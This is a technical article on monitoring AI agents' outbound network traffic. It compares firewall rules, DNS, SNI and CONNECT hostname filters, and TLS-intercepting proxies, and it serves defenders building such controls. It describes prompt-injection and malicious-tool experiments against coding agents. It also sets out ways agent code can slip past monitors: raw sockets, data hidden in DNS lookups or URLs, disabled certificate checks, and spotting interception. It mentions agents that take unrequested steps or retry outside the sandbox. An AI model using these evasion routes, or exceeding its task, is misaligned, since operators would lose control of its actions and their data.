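# TLS inspection of AI agent traffic: what monitors gain by seeing hostnames and URLs, and what it costs

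## What an agent's outbound request contains and who can read it

TLS inspection means decrypting network traffic between the two computers exchanging it, reading it, and encrypting it again before sending it on. Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that protects most internet connections, including every web page whose address begins with "https". Companies have long inspected their own staff's traffic this way. The same equipment can inspect the traffic of an AI agent, which is a language model that acts through tools such as a shell or a browser. The agent repeatedly runs a command, reads the output and chooses the next command.

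Many operators run the agent's code in a sandbox (an isolated container or virtual machine) and control its egress, the traffic that leaves it. The simplest control is a port-level firewall rule, which allows or refuses connections by IP address, port number and transport protocol without decrypting traffic. A proxy that decrypts the traffic gives its operator far more detail but also creates problems. How much more detail depends on what a request contains and how much of it TLS leaves unencrypted.

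### One request, step by step

Suppose an agent is fixing a bug in a billing program and needs the list of open bug reports. In its shell, it runs `curl`, a common program for fetching things from the web, with the URL `https://code.example/acme/billing/issues?state=open`. According to *HTTP Semantics*, a standard published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a client such as `curl` looks up the host's IP address, opens a TCP connection to it, secures the connection with TLS, and only then sends the request.

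The lookup goes through the Domain Name System (DNS). *DNS Privacy Considerations* (Wicinski, 2021) describes how software on the client machine sends the name to a recursive resolver, a server that does the searching. If its cache is empty, the resolver queries the root name servers, then the servers for the last part of the name, then the domain's own servers, which return the address. Each of these servers receives the full name unless the resolver trims its queries to the part that server needs. According to Wicinski, almost all DNS traffic was still unencrypted in 2021, but two ways of encrypting it, DNS over TLS and DNS over HTTPS, were becoming more common.

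In a sandbox, who runs the DNS resolver matters more than whether lookups are encrypted. An operator who runs the resolver and blocks all others can log nearly every name the agent's code looks up, even if the lookups are encrypted in transit. The log misses connections to hard-coded IP addresses, which need no lookup, and lookups sent to an outside resolver over HTTPS, which look like ordinary web connections.

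The next protocol is TCP (Transmission Control Protocol), which carries an ordered stream of bytes between two machines. Every packet carries IP addresses and port numbers unencrypted, because the network needs the addresses to deliver it. The receiving machine uses the destination port to choose which program handles the connection. The default port for `https` is 443, but whoever controls a server can run any service on that port.

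The client and server then perform the TLS handshake. Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* divides it into three phases, which exchange keys, set other parameters and authenticate. The client first sends a ClientHello message, which contains a random number, the protocol versions and ciphers it supports, and normally its half of the key exchange. The message usually also contains the Server Name Indication (SNI), a field with the name of the host the client wants to reach, here `code.example`. A machine that serves hundreds of sites needs that name to pick the right certificate. The server replies with a ServerHello, which contains its half of the key exchange. Both sides can then compute the same keys from the two halves, but an eavesdropper who has copied both messages cannot.

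In TLS 1.3, everything after the ServerHello is encrypted, including the server's certificate, which earlier versions sent in the clear. A certificate links a hostname to a public key and is signed by a certificate authority (CA), whose signature clients accept as proof of the link. The server also signs the handshake so far with its private key, to prove that it holds the key and has not just copied someone else's certificate. The client checks this signature, checks that the certificate matches the host it wanted to reach, and checks that the chain of signatures leads back to a CA in its trust store, the list of CAs it accepts. A proxy that reads the traffic must pass the same checks, usually by using its own CA, which the operator has added to the client's trust store.

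The client partly determines what happens when the certificate check fails. The IETF standard requires a browser to either get the user's confirmation or end the connection. It says an automated client should end the connection, but allows its developers to include a setting that disables the check. `curl` has such a setting, and an agent with unrestricted shell access can use it.

The client sends the HTTP request only at this point. The request consists of a method, a target, header fields and sometimes a body. The method here is `GET`, which retrieves data, whereas `POST` submits it. The target is `/acme/billing/issues?state=open`. The headers repeat the hostname, identify the client software, and often carry a secret such as an access token. The server returns a status code, its own headers and the content. TLS encrypts all of this in both directions but does not hide how much data is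 sent. Rescorla notes that the endpoints can pad their records to obscure the lengths. If they don't, an observer can tell a forty-megabyte upload from a two-kilobyte one without decrypting either.

The hostname in the ClientHello, known as the SNI, is becoming a less reliable source of information. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026), which the IETF published in March 2026, specifies a method for encrypting it. The company that hosts a site publishes a public key, typically through DNS. The client uses the key to encrypt its real ClientHello and places the result inside an outer one with innocuous contents. An observer then learns which hosting provider the client is connecting to, but not which of the provider's sites. This works only if the site has published a key and the client supports the method. Even then, the name can leak through an unencrypted DNS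 lookup or an address that only one site uses. But lookups can also be encrypted, and many servers host several domains on one address. In such settings, Rescorla and colleagues write, the SNI is the main explicit signal of a server's identity still available to an observer.

The table puts the stages together for an observer who sits outside the sandbox, on the path of the traffic, and decrypts nothing.

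| Stage | Readable without decryption | Not readable |
|---|---|---|
| DNS lookup, unencrypted | The full hostname and the address returned | Nothing |
| DNS lookup, encrypted | The resolver's address; size and timing | The hostname, unless the observer runs the resolver |
| TCP connection | IP addresses and ports of both ends | Nothing |
| ClientHello, ordinary | The hostname in the SNI; the versions and ciphers on offer | Nothing |
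| ClientHello, encrypted | The name of the hosting provider's front server | The hostname of the site itself |
| Rest of the handshake (TLS 1.3) | The server's choice of cipher; size and timing | The certificate |
| HTTP request | Approximate length; timing | Method, path, query, headers, body |
| HTTP response | Approximate length; timing | Status code, headers, content |

### What a hostname is, and what a URL adds

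*DNS Terminology* (Hoffman and Fujiwara, 2024) notes that the founding documents of the DNS never define "hostname". Those documents instead describe domain names, which are ordered lists of labels that people write with dots in between. Each label can be up to 63 bytes long and the whole name up to 255. "Hostname" usually means a domain name whose labels contain only letters, digits and hyphens, though some people use it for the first label alone, such as `printer` in `printer.admin.example.com`. Here it always means the full name, as it appears in the SNI field or in a web address.

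Domain names match by whole labels, the parts between the dots. `api.code.example` is a subdomain of `code.example`, but `mycode.example` is a different domain that may well have a different owner. A filter that checks only whether a name ends in the characters `code.example` would wrongly treat both as subdomains.

A URL, the everyday word for a web address, contains the hostname and a good deal else. The standards speak of URIs, a slightly wider class. Berners-Lee (2005), in *URI Generic Syntax*, gives the parts in order, and the agent's request from above has most of them:

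- The scheme is `https`.
- The host is `code.example`.
- The port is absent, so the default of 443 applies.
- The path is `/acme/billing/issues`. It has levels, like the path of a file on a disk, and on this site the first two levels are an account and one of its repositories.
- The query, after the question mark, is `state=open`. It holds further data with no such levels.
- A fragment could follow after a `#`. The client keeps this part to itself and never sends it.

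A URL adds a path and query to the hostname. It can also include the port, but an observer already has that from TCP. On a site with a single purpose and a single owner, the path and query may add little. On a site where millions of people keep their own pages, the hostname identifies the company that runs the servers, and the account appears in the path.

A URL doesn't include the request's method, headers or body, so an observer who sees only the URL knows which page the request concerned but not what the client sent there. In discussions of monitoring, people often say "seeing the URL" when they mean seeing the whole request. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can read the whole request, but its operator may log only the URLs, and those logs support fewer conclusions than logs of full requests.

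Names and URLs can also carry data out. The IETF standard recommends that software handle URIs of at least 8,000 bytes, which is more than enough for a private key. A `GET` request is meant to retrieve data, but it can therefore also send a secret in its query. A DNS lookup can do the same with smaller amounts of data. A domain's name servers receive lookups for the names below it, and whoever runs those servers can read any data placed in the labels. The data leaves before any TCP connection opens.

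### Why agents make the question pressing

An ordinary server program contacts a few destinations that its developers know in advance, but the destinations that a software-repair agent needs change with the task. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026), a study of defences for software-engineering agents, describes systems that run free-form shell commands, write and execute code, and send network requests at their own discretion, on a developer's machine or a build server. Nobody has reviewed the code that sends these requests, because the agent has just written it.

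Nearly all of this traffic goes to port 443, including package downloads, most uploads to code-hosting sites, calls to the language model, and many calls to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agents use tools provided by other people. Joos and Pradel point out that installing a package and sending stolen data to an attacker's server both appear to the operating system as a connection to some IP address on port 443. Sending data to a party that is not authorised to have it is called data exfiltration.

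The same study combined 85 malicious goals, such as stealing data and altering system files, with real bug-fixing tasks. It delivered each goal by four routes and counted an attack as successful if it took effect in the test environment. With no defence in place, 338 of the 340 attacks (99.41%) succeeded. This indicates that an operator should not count on the model to refuse, but it does not measure how often attacks succeed in the outside world. The researchers planted every attack, and some required the agent only to do its normal work, such as running the tests. Many of the goals also involve no network traffic.

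Harmful traffic can start in three different ways, and they leave different traces.

In a prompt injection attack, somebody plants instructions in material an agent reads, such as a bug report, a web page or the output of a tool, and the agent follows them. Because the agent issues the harmful command itself, the command appears in the record of its actions, often with a plausible reason beside it. In the experiment, the injected text presented the attack as a setup step that had to come first.

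With a malicious tool or dependency, the model may do nothing more than start the program that causes the harm. One tool in the study checks whether a patch is well formed, as advertised, but also deletes a system file without reporting it. Code in a poisoned repository can act the same way when the agent runs the test suite. Such a tool could just as easily open a connection, and someone reading the agent's commands would see only a harmless call with a normal result. The connection would be visible only in the network traffic or on the machine itself, which is the best reason to monitor outbound traffic at any level of detail.

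An agent can also exceed its task without an attacker's involvement, by inventing a step that nobody requested or pursuing its goal by means its owner would have forbidden. Joos and Pradel include misalignment and hallucination among the model weaknesses they guard against, but each of their 340 test cases contains an attacker's payload, so their results do not cover this case. The traffic probably looks different too. An attacker stealing data needs somewhere to receive it, often their own server, though the study also allows for attackers who use their own pages on legitimate services. An agent that overreaches on its own is more likely to contact well-known sites, using credentials its owner gave it.

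### Five connections from one bug fix

A single case will serve for comparing the methods of control. A developer asks an agent to fix a bug in the billing program, whose code belongs to the account `acme` on the hosting site `code.example`. The agent works in a sandbox with a shell. In the course of an hour, five connections leave the sandbox:

- (a) A download of a software package from `packages.example`, a public registry, over HTTPS.
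- (b) A push of the corrected code to the owner's repository, at `code.example/acme/billing`, over HTTPS.
- (c) A post to a repository that belongs to a stranger, at `code.example/zed/notes`, also over HTTPS.
- (d) An HTTPS `POST` to `metrics.example`, a host that neither the developer nor the operator has heard of. It appears to collect telemetry, meaning automatic reports on how a program is running.
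- (e) A connection to a database at `db.example` on port 5432, in the database's own protocol. It involves no HTTP, and therefore no method, path or headers.

An observer who decrypts nothing sees the first four as TLS connections to port 443. If the hostname in the SNI is legible, it separates (a) and (d) from the others, but (b) and (c) share a hostname and quite possibly an IP address. They may also share a method, since a push over HTTPS sends its data by `POST`. The account name that distinguishes them is in the encrypted path. There is no path to uncover for (e). Joos and Pradel's system passes all network traffic through a decrypting proxy, but for raw TCP connections the proxy could report only the destination host and port.

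## Port-level rules and hostname filters: deciding without decryption

A port-level firewall rule passes or drops packets that match a protocol, a range of addresses and often a port. A default action applies to packets that match no rule. When the default is to drop, the rules amount to an allowlist, and the firewall blocks traffic to any destination they don't permit.

INNOQ's *I sandboxed my coding agents. Now I control their network*, a developer's account from March 2026, describes running coding agents in a virtual machine whose firewall drops every outgoing packet unless it fits one of five exceptions. A packet may stay within the machine, belong to an already open connection, carry a DNS query on port 53, go to local containers such as test databases, or go to port 8888 on the host computer, where a proxy listens. An agent that tries to connect directly to a website gets no answer.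 The firewall runs inside the same virtual machine as the agents, so it works only as long as they can't obtain administrator rights and rewrite the rules.

### What an address and a port can settle

Port-level rules work well when a decision depends on neither the hostname nor the content, such as blocking an entire protocol. Docker's *Network policies*, the March 2026 documentation for a product that runs agents in small virtual machines, states that the sandbox blocks raw TCP and UDP connections to outside services and allows only HTTP and HTTPS through a proxy. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, similarly lets sandboxed shell commands reach the network only through a proxy. This blocks `ping` and all UDP traffic, including HTTP/3.

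Such rules also work well for blocking fixed internal addresses. By default, Docker blocks the three ranges reserved for private networks, including every address that begins with 10, and the addresses a machine uses to reach itself. It also blocks the range that contains 169.254.169.254, where a program on a cloud server can get information about that server, often including temporary credentials. These ranges rarely change and no public website uses them, so blocking them seldom stops anything by mistake. It does little to restrict traffic to the public internet, though, and Docker's default policy permits everything else.

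A port-level rule also suits connection (e) in the bug-fixing example, the one to the database. If `db.example` has a fixed address, the operator can allow port 5432 for that address and block that port for every other address. But the operator has to know the connection exists. *Envoy SNI egress gateway* (rig-research, 2026), an engineering log about controlling agents' egress on a small cluster, lists port 5432 among the things the final rules must allow, because the first attempt left it out.

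Port-level rules can also be too loose. The INNOQ rules allow traffic on port 53 to any address on the internet, which is more than DNS requires. The developer plans to narrow this access to stop data leaving through DNS.

### Why addresses fail on the public web

Suppose an operator wants an agent to reach only its model provider. A port-level rule for this needs the provider's IP addresses. According to rig-research, such rules failed for `api.anthropic.com`, which is behind Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for millions of websites. The name might resolve to an address beginning with 162.159 one day and 104 the next. The operator could permit all of Cloudflare's addresses, but the agent could then reach Cloudflare's other customers too.

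A script that looks up the name every few minutes and updates the rule would keep up with address changes, but if two sites share an address, a rule that permits one would still permit the other. Approving addresses by hand is worse. The INNOQ developer considered it and gave up, mainly because the firewall showed only addresses, with no way to tell which domains they belonged to.

The port is no help either, because connections (a) to (d) all go to 443 and would get the same verdict.

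### Three places to read a hostname

A hostname filter checks the requested hostname against a list. It can get the name from a DNS query, the SNI field in the TLS handshake, or a request to a proxy, all without decrypting the TLS connection. In all three cases, software inside the sandbox supplies the name. The cases differ in who then chooses the IP address, which determines whether the filter can tie the name to the connection.

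With a DNS filter, the operator's resolver refuses to look up names that are not on the list, which happens before any connection opens. But the client chooses the address it connects to, and the resolver cannot verify that the client uses the address it was given or that it asked for one at all. An operator can reduce this problem by having the firewall allow connections only to addresses the resolver has recently returned, although this again admits every site that shares those addresses.

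An SNI filter reads the hostname from the ClientHello. The AWS guide *Control which domains your AI agents can access* (2026) uses this method for agents that browse the web or run code. A firewall compares the SNI in the agent's traffic with a list and drops connections to unlisted domains. Because the ClientHello is sent only after a TCP connection opens, the firewall has to allow that connection first, so even a refused host receives a connection attempt from the operator's address. AWS warns against the stricter default setting, which drops the first packet and leaves the firewall with no name to inspect.

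In the AWS design, the client supplies the hostname and chooses the IP address separately. AWS acknowledges that the firewall identifies destinations by the SNI and the HTTP `Host` header, not by IP address, so traffic with manipulated headers could get past the filter. AWS recommends adding DNS filtering, and IP address rules for the most important blocked destinations. TLS 1.3 encrypts the server's certificate, so a filter can't check the hostname against it without decryption either.

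Some SNI filters make the connection themselves. agentgateway's *Egress proxy*, the documentation of an open-source proxy for agents, describes a mode that reads the SNI, looks up that hostname, connects to the resulting address and passes the encrypted bytes along. The gateway that rig-research tested works the same way. It let connections to Anthropic, GitHub and a container registry through to the real servers, and reset those to `google.com` and `example.com`. The address the client chose doesn't matter, because the proxy connects only to the address it looked up.

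The third source is CONNECT, an HTTP method that a client uses to ask an explicit proxy (one the client is configured to use) to open a tunnel to a given host and port. For the push in connection (b), `git` would send `CONNECT code.example:443`. The proxy checks the name, looks up the address and opens the connection, and the client then performs its TLS handshake with the server through the tunnel. Because the proxy opens the connection itself, it can reliably identify the machine it has connected to, and it can refuse the request before contacting that machine.

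A proxy can also check the address a hostname resolves to. Claude Code's proxy resolves each permitted hostname and refuses the connection if the name leads only to local addresses, including 169.254.169.254. Before version 2.1.284, it connected to whatever address a permitted name resolved to. Docker also applies its address rules after the lookup, but skips them for hosts the operator has explicitly allowed.

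A CONNECT proxy can also require a password from the client, so an operator can give each agent its own account and log. agentgateway supports this only when it matches on the CONNECT request, not on the SNI. A CONNECT filter answers a forbidden request with an HTTP error, whereas an SNI filter has already accepted the connection and can only break it, which looks to the client like a TLS fault. An agent that gets an unexplained TLS error may spend several steps trying to fix it. Anthropic avoids this by including the blocked host's name in the command's result.

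CONNECT filtering only works for programs that use the proxy. `curl`, `npm` and `git` over HTTPS read the environment variables that contain the proxy's address, but according to Anthropic, most database drivers and plain `ssh` ignore them. In a sandbox with no other route out, those programs fail, even when their destination is on the list. If there is another route, they bypass the filter. The INNOQ setup therefore needs both its proxy, which filters by hostname, and its port-level firewall rules, which stop the agent from bypassing the proxy.

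The proxy and its clients must also support the same connection method. rig-research first pointed its agents' proxy variables at a gateway that could read only SNI. The agents sent CONNECT requests, which the gateway could not process, so every connection failed, including the permitted ones. The engineers then changed the cluster's DNS so that permitted names resolved to the gateway. This also diverted traffic from an unrelated deployment tool, so they limited the change to the agents. With this setup, both the resolver and the gateway hold a copy of the allowlist. If a name is missing from the gateway's copy, the lookup succeeds but the connection fails.

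| Source of the name | Who chooses the address | When a refusal comes | What the filter misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNS query | The client | Before any connection opens | Connections without a lookup; lookups through another resolver |
| SNI, read by a firewall on the path | The client | After TCP opens to the destination | Connections without a readable SNI |
| SNI, read by a proxy that makes the connection | The proxy | After the client reaches the proxy, before the proxy contacts the destination | Connections without a readable SNI |
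| CONNECT request | The proxy | Before the tunnel opens | Programs that ignore the proxy settings, if another route exists |

Wherever a filter gets the hostname, the name a client declares can differ from the real destination of its encrypted request. A proxy that makes its own connections guarantees which machine receives the bytes, but that machine may serve thousands of sites.

### When the SNI is encrypted

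Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) affects the three methods unequally. It encrypts the real ClientHello and puts it inside an outer one, whose SNI names the hosting provider's front server. The standard calls this the public name, and Cloudflare's is `cloudflare-ech.com`. The server continues the handshake with the inner message if it can decrypt it. If it can't, perhaps because the client's copy of the key is out of date, it answers the outer message. The client then checks the certificate for the public name, sends no data over that connection, and may try again with a newer key from the server.

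Rescorla and colleagues also specify that a client that supports ECH but has no key for a site should send a dummy extension filled with random bytes, so that networks have less reason to treat real ECH traffic differently. A filter that dropped every ClientHello with the extension would mostly block connections that carry the dummy, where the real SNI is readable.

For *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello* (2026), Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues checked the DNS records of 13.4 million domains. In February 2025, they found about 1.1 million (8.2%) with active ECH, and Cloudflare ran 99.99% of those. They estimated from Mozilla's data for April to September 2025 that roughly one in five Firefox users made an ECH connection on a given day. Dummy ECH extensions outnumbered real ones by about a hundred to one. Of the 150,778 domains they tested in a browser, 5,207 supported ECH on the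 main domain but had some subdomain, such as `www` or `cdn`, that consistently failed to use it and revealed its name.

These server figures are more than a year old, but the concentration has apparently lasted. In his 30 April newsletter, *ECH Is Done, But Can We Make It Work?*, Ristić (2026) still described Cloudflare as the only server-side supporter. He expected this to change slowly, because OpenSSL, the encryption library behind most web servers, had only just added support in version 4.0, and he thought operating systems would take years to adopt it. The delay also affects agents, because much of their traffic comes from command-line programs, many of which use OpenSSL. Agents that drive Chrome or Firefox can already use ECH.

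The immediate effect of ECH on an SNI allowlist is to block permitted sites. If the operator allows a documentation site hosted by Cloudflare and the agent's browser connects to it with ECH, the filter reads the hostname as `cloudflare-ech.com`, which is not on the list, and refuses the connection. Adding that name would restore the site but also open a very large part of the web, since Hajda and colleagues found that a single Cloudflare configuration often covered more than a million domains. According to AWS's documentation, its firewall also resets the connection when ECH prevents it from reading the SNI, even for customers who have turned on decryption.

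A reset does not make the client try again with a readable name, because the standard forbids falling back to an ordinary ClientHello unless a server with a valid certificate for the public name has shown that ECH is off. Preventing the client from trying ECH works better, and a sandbox operator is well placed to do that. Rescorla and colleagues mention switching ECH off by policy on managed machines. This works for the browser that the operator installed, though perhaps not for a program that the agent downloads later. Ristić describes removing the ECH keys from DNS answers, which requires full control of DNS. A client without a key normally sends its SNI in the clear. The method fails if the client already has the key or can fetch it through another resolver, so it depends on port-level rules that block other resolvers and a hostname filter that blocks DNS over HTTPS.

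ECH does not hide the name in a CONNECT request, because the client has to tell the proxy where to connect before any handshake begins. As ECH spreads, this becomes a strong reason to prefer explicit proxies for agents. But the benefit depends on the product's settings. In the agentgateway mode that reads SNI, the client also sends a CONNECT request, but the proxy checks the SNI inside the tunnel against its list, so ECH would still interfere with the matching.

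### One host, two owners

Suppose the operator's allowlist for the bug-fixing task contains `packages.example` and `code.example`. The filter allows the package download (a) and the push to the owner's repository (b) but blocks the telemetry upload (d), because `metrics.example` is not listed. This improves on a port-level rule, which could not separate (d) from the others unless the operator knew every address involved. A DNS or SNI log would also record the hostname for the operator to investigate.

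The post to a stranger's repository (c) also goes through. Its DNS query, SNI and CONNECT request all contain `code.example`, as they do for (b), so no hostname list can allow one and block the other. If the operator removes `code.example` from the list, the agent can't deliver the fix.

A hostname filter can tell a service's customers apart only if the service gives each one a separate hostname and the operator lists those names individually. The sample allowlist in the AWS guide includes `.amazonaws.com`, whose leading dot covers all subdomains. The guide warns that this entry admits public storage buckets and other endpoints that customers host on AWS. It suggests reaching Amazon's own services through private connections and listing only the outside domains that an agent needs.

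Lists also tend to grow with use. Some pages on `docs.aws.amazon.com` don't display fully until the operator adds `awsstatic.com` and `cloudfront.net`, the shared domain of Amazon's content delivery network. How much a list grows depends on what the agent does. The INNOQ developer needs only twelve entries and rarely changes them, but those agents write code and do not search the web. A research agent that follows links to unfamiliar sites would need either a much longer list or a person to approve each new name.

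### What agent products filter, and what their makers warn about

Several products for agents filter by hostname alone, at least by default, including the shell sandbox in Claude Code as of October 2026. Its list of allowed domains starts empty. In an interactive session, either the user or a classifier model decides whether to allow each new host, depending on the permission mode. According to Anthropic, the sandbox's proxy relies on the hostname the client supplies and does not inspect TLS by default. Anthropic lists the resulting limitations: the proxy does not examine the contents of encrypted connections, broad entries such as `github.com` can open a path for data exfiltration, and code in the sandbox may be able to reach hosts that are not on the list. It tells users who want stronger guarantees to install their own decrypting proxy. An experimental setting makes the built-in proxy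 decrypt traffic too, but only to insert credentials into requests, not to filter content.

Some of the gaps are unrelated to encryption. The sandbox is off unless the user enables it, and it covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Claude's built-in tool for fetching web pages follows separate permission rules, and MCP servers on the same machine run with the user's full access. When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside unless the user or an administrator has disabled this. The permission mode determines how the retry is approved. An allowlist entry without a port number permits every port on that host. An operator who reads only the allowlist could easily overestimate how much of the agent's traffic it governs.

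AWS also acknowledges that its firewall's domain filtering cannot inspect encrypted requests or responses. An agent might look up a blocked domain and connect to its address directly, so AWS recommends adding a DNS filter. By default, the domain rules cover only traffic that starts in the firewall's own virtual network. A company that routes several networks through one firewall has to add the others to a setting, or their traffic bypasses the domain filter. In November 2025, AWS (2025) announced a preview of an explicit proxy. It says the proxy protects against attempts to spoof the domain name or the SNI, but does not explain how in the announcement.

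Docker's proxy decrypts HTTPS by default, but users can list destinations whose traffic it should forward without decrypting. For those destinations, the proxy acts as a hostname filter. It still enforces the domain and port of the initial connection, but it can't tell whether the request inside matches them. Docker warns that a user who puts `github.com` on this bypass list loses all visibility into what the agent does there. The *Agentic Workflow Firewall* from GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, filters by domain without decrypting by default. An operator who wants to restrict an agent to certain URL paths has to turn on SSL Bump, which decrypts the traffic.

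## TLS interception: how a proxy comes to read the URL

The push to the owner's repository (b) and the post to a stranger's (c) differ in the URL path, which only the two ends of a TLS session can read. TLS interception makes the proxy one of those ends. The agent's program sets up an encrypted session with the proxy, the proxy sets up a second one with the real server, and the proxy can read each request it passes between them. *WAREX* (2025), which uses such a proxy to feed faulty pages to web agents, calls this "split TLS".

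### One intercepted request

The client's certificate check normally prevents this. mitmproxy, an open-source intercepting proxy, passes the check by acting as a CA itself. For connection (c), the sequence runs as follows:

1. Before the agent starts, the proxy generates a CA, which consists of a private key and a matching certificate. The operator adds the certificate to the sandbox's trust store and keeps the key outside the sandbox.
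2. The agent's program opens a connection to `code.example` on port 443. The connection ends up at the proxy, either because the program sent the proxy a CONNECT request or because the network redirected the packets.
3. The program sends its ClientHello, with `code.example` in the SNI. The proxy reads the name but does not answer yet.
4. The proxy opens its own TLS connection to the real `code.example` and checks the server's certificate. The program never sees that certificate, so nobody else will catch a bad one.
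5. The proxy makes a new certificate for the same hostnames and signs it with its CA key.
6. The proxy completes the program's handshake with the new certificate. The name matches and the signature leads to a trusted CA, so the program accepts it.
7. The program sends its `POST` request. The proxy decrypts it, compares it with the operator's rules and writes a log entry.
8. If the rules allow the request, the proxy encrypts it again and sends it to the server over the second connection. The response returns the same way, and the proxy can read or change that too.

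mitmproxy contacts the real server before answering the client because it needs the names in the server's certificate. A CONNECT request may contain only an IP address, and one certificate often covers several hostnames, so copying the whole list is the safest way to satisfy the client. The drawback is that the server receives a connection from the operator's address even if the proxy then blocks the request because of its path. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)*, the documentation of a proxy for the company's Hermes agent, describes a different order. iron-proxy checks the requested name against an allowlist, makes a certificate for that name, reads the request, and only then forwards it.

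Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) hinders an intercepting proxy less than it hinders an SNI filter. The proxy can't decrypt the inner ClientHello, so it answers the outer one with a certificate for the hosting provider's public name. Because the sandbox trusts the proxy's CA, a client that follows the standard should conclude that ECH is off and retry with the real hostname unencrypted. This works only if the proxy's allowlist allows the public name.

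Good measurements of the time this takes are scarce. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes the latency of the company's proxy as "extremely minimal" but gives no figure. The closest measurement is in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), which tested a relay that forwards requests to language models. For a small request, the relay added a median of 3.7 milliseconds when it ran as an ordinary process and 5.7 milliseconds when it ran inside a protected area of memory, compared with about a second for the model call. However, the relay does not impersonate other servers, and the 3.7 milliseconds exclude the time needed to open connections. An intercepting proxy has to complete a second handshake for each new connection, and according to mitmproxy's *About Certificates*, the client waits while the proxy contacts the server. This would slow an agent that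 opens many short connections more than one that keeps a few open.

### Getting programs to trust the CA

A sandbox usually has several trust stores, because programming languages and tools keep their own. *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, by simedw, describes a production system built on mitmproxy that sets five environment variables to cover OpenSSL, Python's `requests` library, Node.js, `curl` and gRPC. A program the operator misses will report a TLS error. Some programs refuse the proxy's certificate anyway, because they accept only certificates or keys fixed in advance.

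Sandbox products try to do this work for the user. When Cloudflare's sandbox starts, it searches the usual locations for CA lists on the main Linux systems and sets the common variables, according to *Handle outbound traffic* (last updated August 2026), but Cloudflare promises only a "best effort".

Nous Research points out that the variables for Python and `curl` replace the system's list of CAs, whereas the one for Node.js adds to it. A Python program that bypassed the proxy would therefore reject the certificate of nearly every real website, because it trusts only the proxy's CA, but a Node.js program would still connect. Nous Research adds an option that makes Node.js use the replaced list, but still warns against running untrusted Node.js code that opens its own network sockets. The replaced list is a weak barrier even for Python, because code in the sandbox can turn off certificate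 checking or supply its own list.

### What "transparent" means

A transparent proxy receives traffic without any proxy setting on the client. The program tries to connect directly to the server, and a firewall rule sends the packets to the proxy instead. The firewall records the original destination, and the proxy retrieves it. The program sends no CONNECT request, so the proxy takes the hostname from the SNI.

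*How to Inspect Sandbox Traffic with mitmproxy*, a guide from the sandbox rental company Freestyle, sets this up on a separate machine. The sandbox's default route leads to that machine, whose firewall redirects traffic on TCP ports 80 and 443 to mitmproxy. To test the setup, the guide removes every proxy variable and runs `curl`, and the request still appears decrypted in mitmproxy.

A transparent proxy doesn't require the client to have a proxy address, but the client must still trust the operator's CA, so the operator has to change the sandbox. Operators should also assume that an agent that looks for interception will find it. Running `curl -v` on an HTTPS address prints the certificate's issuer, which will be the operator's CA rather than a public one. In Cloudflare's sandboxes, the CA certificate is in a file with the company's name in its path. Nous Research sets an environment variable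 specifically so that the agent can tell it is behind the proxy.

The server can sometimes detect the interception too. The proxy's TLS software sends the ClientHello with its own choice of versions and ciphers, while the headers inside the session may identify the client as Chrome. A server can detect the mismatch by comparing the ClientHello with the one Chrome normally sends.

The word "transparent" has other, conflicting meanings in documentation. In older HTTP standards, a "non-transparent" proxy was one that modified content. Nottingham (2011) noted on a W3C mailing list that the term had since come to mean something else in common usage. devsandbox's *Proxy Mode*, the manual for an open-source sandbox, uses "transparent" for a mode in which the proxy does not decrypt HTTPS. Someone who chose that mode expecting interception without client settings would get a log of hostnames rather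 than URLs.

### Explicit proxies and the programs that ignore them

simedw shows how little it takes to avoid an explicit proxy when the network leaves another route: a few lines of Python open a socket to `bad-site.com` and post the word "secret". Putting the container on a Docker network with no route to the internet was an improvement, but lookups could still leave through Docker's own DNS resolver, and services on the host computer remained within reach.

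In the final design, the firewall allows each agent run to connect only to the proxy's address and port. The variables remain, but only to help programs find the proxy. NVIDIA's OpenShell, software for running agents in sandboxes, goes further by giving containers under Docker no network connection at all, according to *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*. The proxy is part of a supervisor program outside the sandbox, and a local socket carries the containers' requests to that program.

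| | Transparent proxy | Explicit proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the sandbox | CA certificate | CA certificate and proxy address |
| Source of the hostname | SNI | CONNECT request, then SNI |
| DNS in the sandbox | Needed, because the program looks up the server's address | Can be off, because the proxy does the lookup |
| A program that ignores proxy settings | Intercepted on the redirected ports | Fails, or escapes if there is another route |
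| Telling agents apart | By network address | By a password or token sent to the proxy |

mitmproxy's documentation recommends explicit mode as the simplest and most reliable. For agents, the DNS row is a further argument for it, since an operator who removes DNS from the sandbox also prevents the agent from sending data out in lookups. simedw does this and puts a short-lived token in the proxy's address, which tells the proxy which customer and run a request belongs to. A transparent proxy suits software that has no proxy setting or doesn't respect it.

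Freestyle describes both modes, and its transparent setup is less strict. It redirects ports 80 and 443 but lets other ports through, so the database connection (e) and HTTPS to a server on port 8443 would both leave uninspected. In the explicit setup, the sandbox has no default route and can reach only the proxy's port, so a direct connection to either server fails. As Freestyle suggests, the operator could tighten the transparent setup by blocking the other ports.

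### The same event in three logs

Suppose that in connection (c) the agent opens an issue in the stranger's repository and pastes in part of the billing program. These illustrative entries show what a port-level firewall, a CONNECT filter and an intercepting proxy might each record:

```
Port-level firewall
14:32:07 ALLOW TCP 10.0.4.7:51846 -> 203.0.113.20:443

CONNECT filter
14:32:07 ALLOW CONNECT code.example:443

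Intercepting proxy
14:32:07 ALLOW POST https://code.example/zed/notes/issues
         content-type=application/json request_bytes=48210 status=201
```

The push to the owner's repository could produce the same first two entries, apart from the time and the client's port number. Only the third entry contains the account name `zed`. It also shows that the program sent about 48 kilobytes and that the server accepted them, since status 201 means the server created something. It doesn't show whether the agent had a good reason to send them, such as reporting a fault in a library that `zed` maintains.

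The proxy's settings or design determine how much it records. Each entry in devsandbox's log can hold the URL, all headers, and the request and response bodies. With decryption off, the log records only the hostname of an HTTPS request, taken from the CONNECT request. Full entries can contain access tokens and private data, which makes the log a target for attackers.

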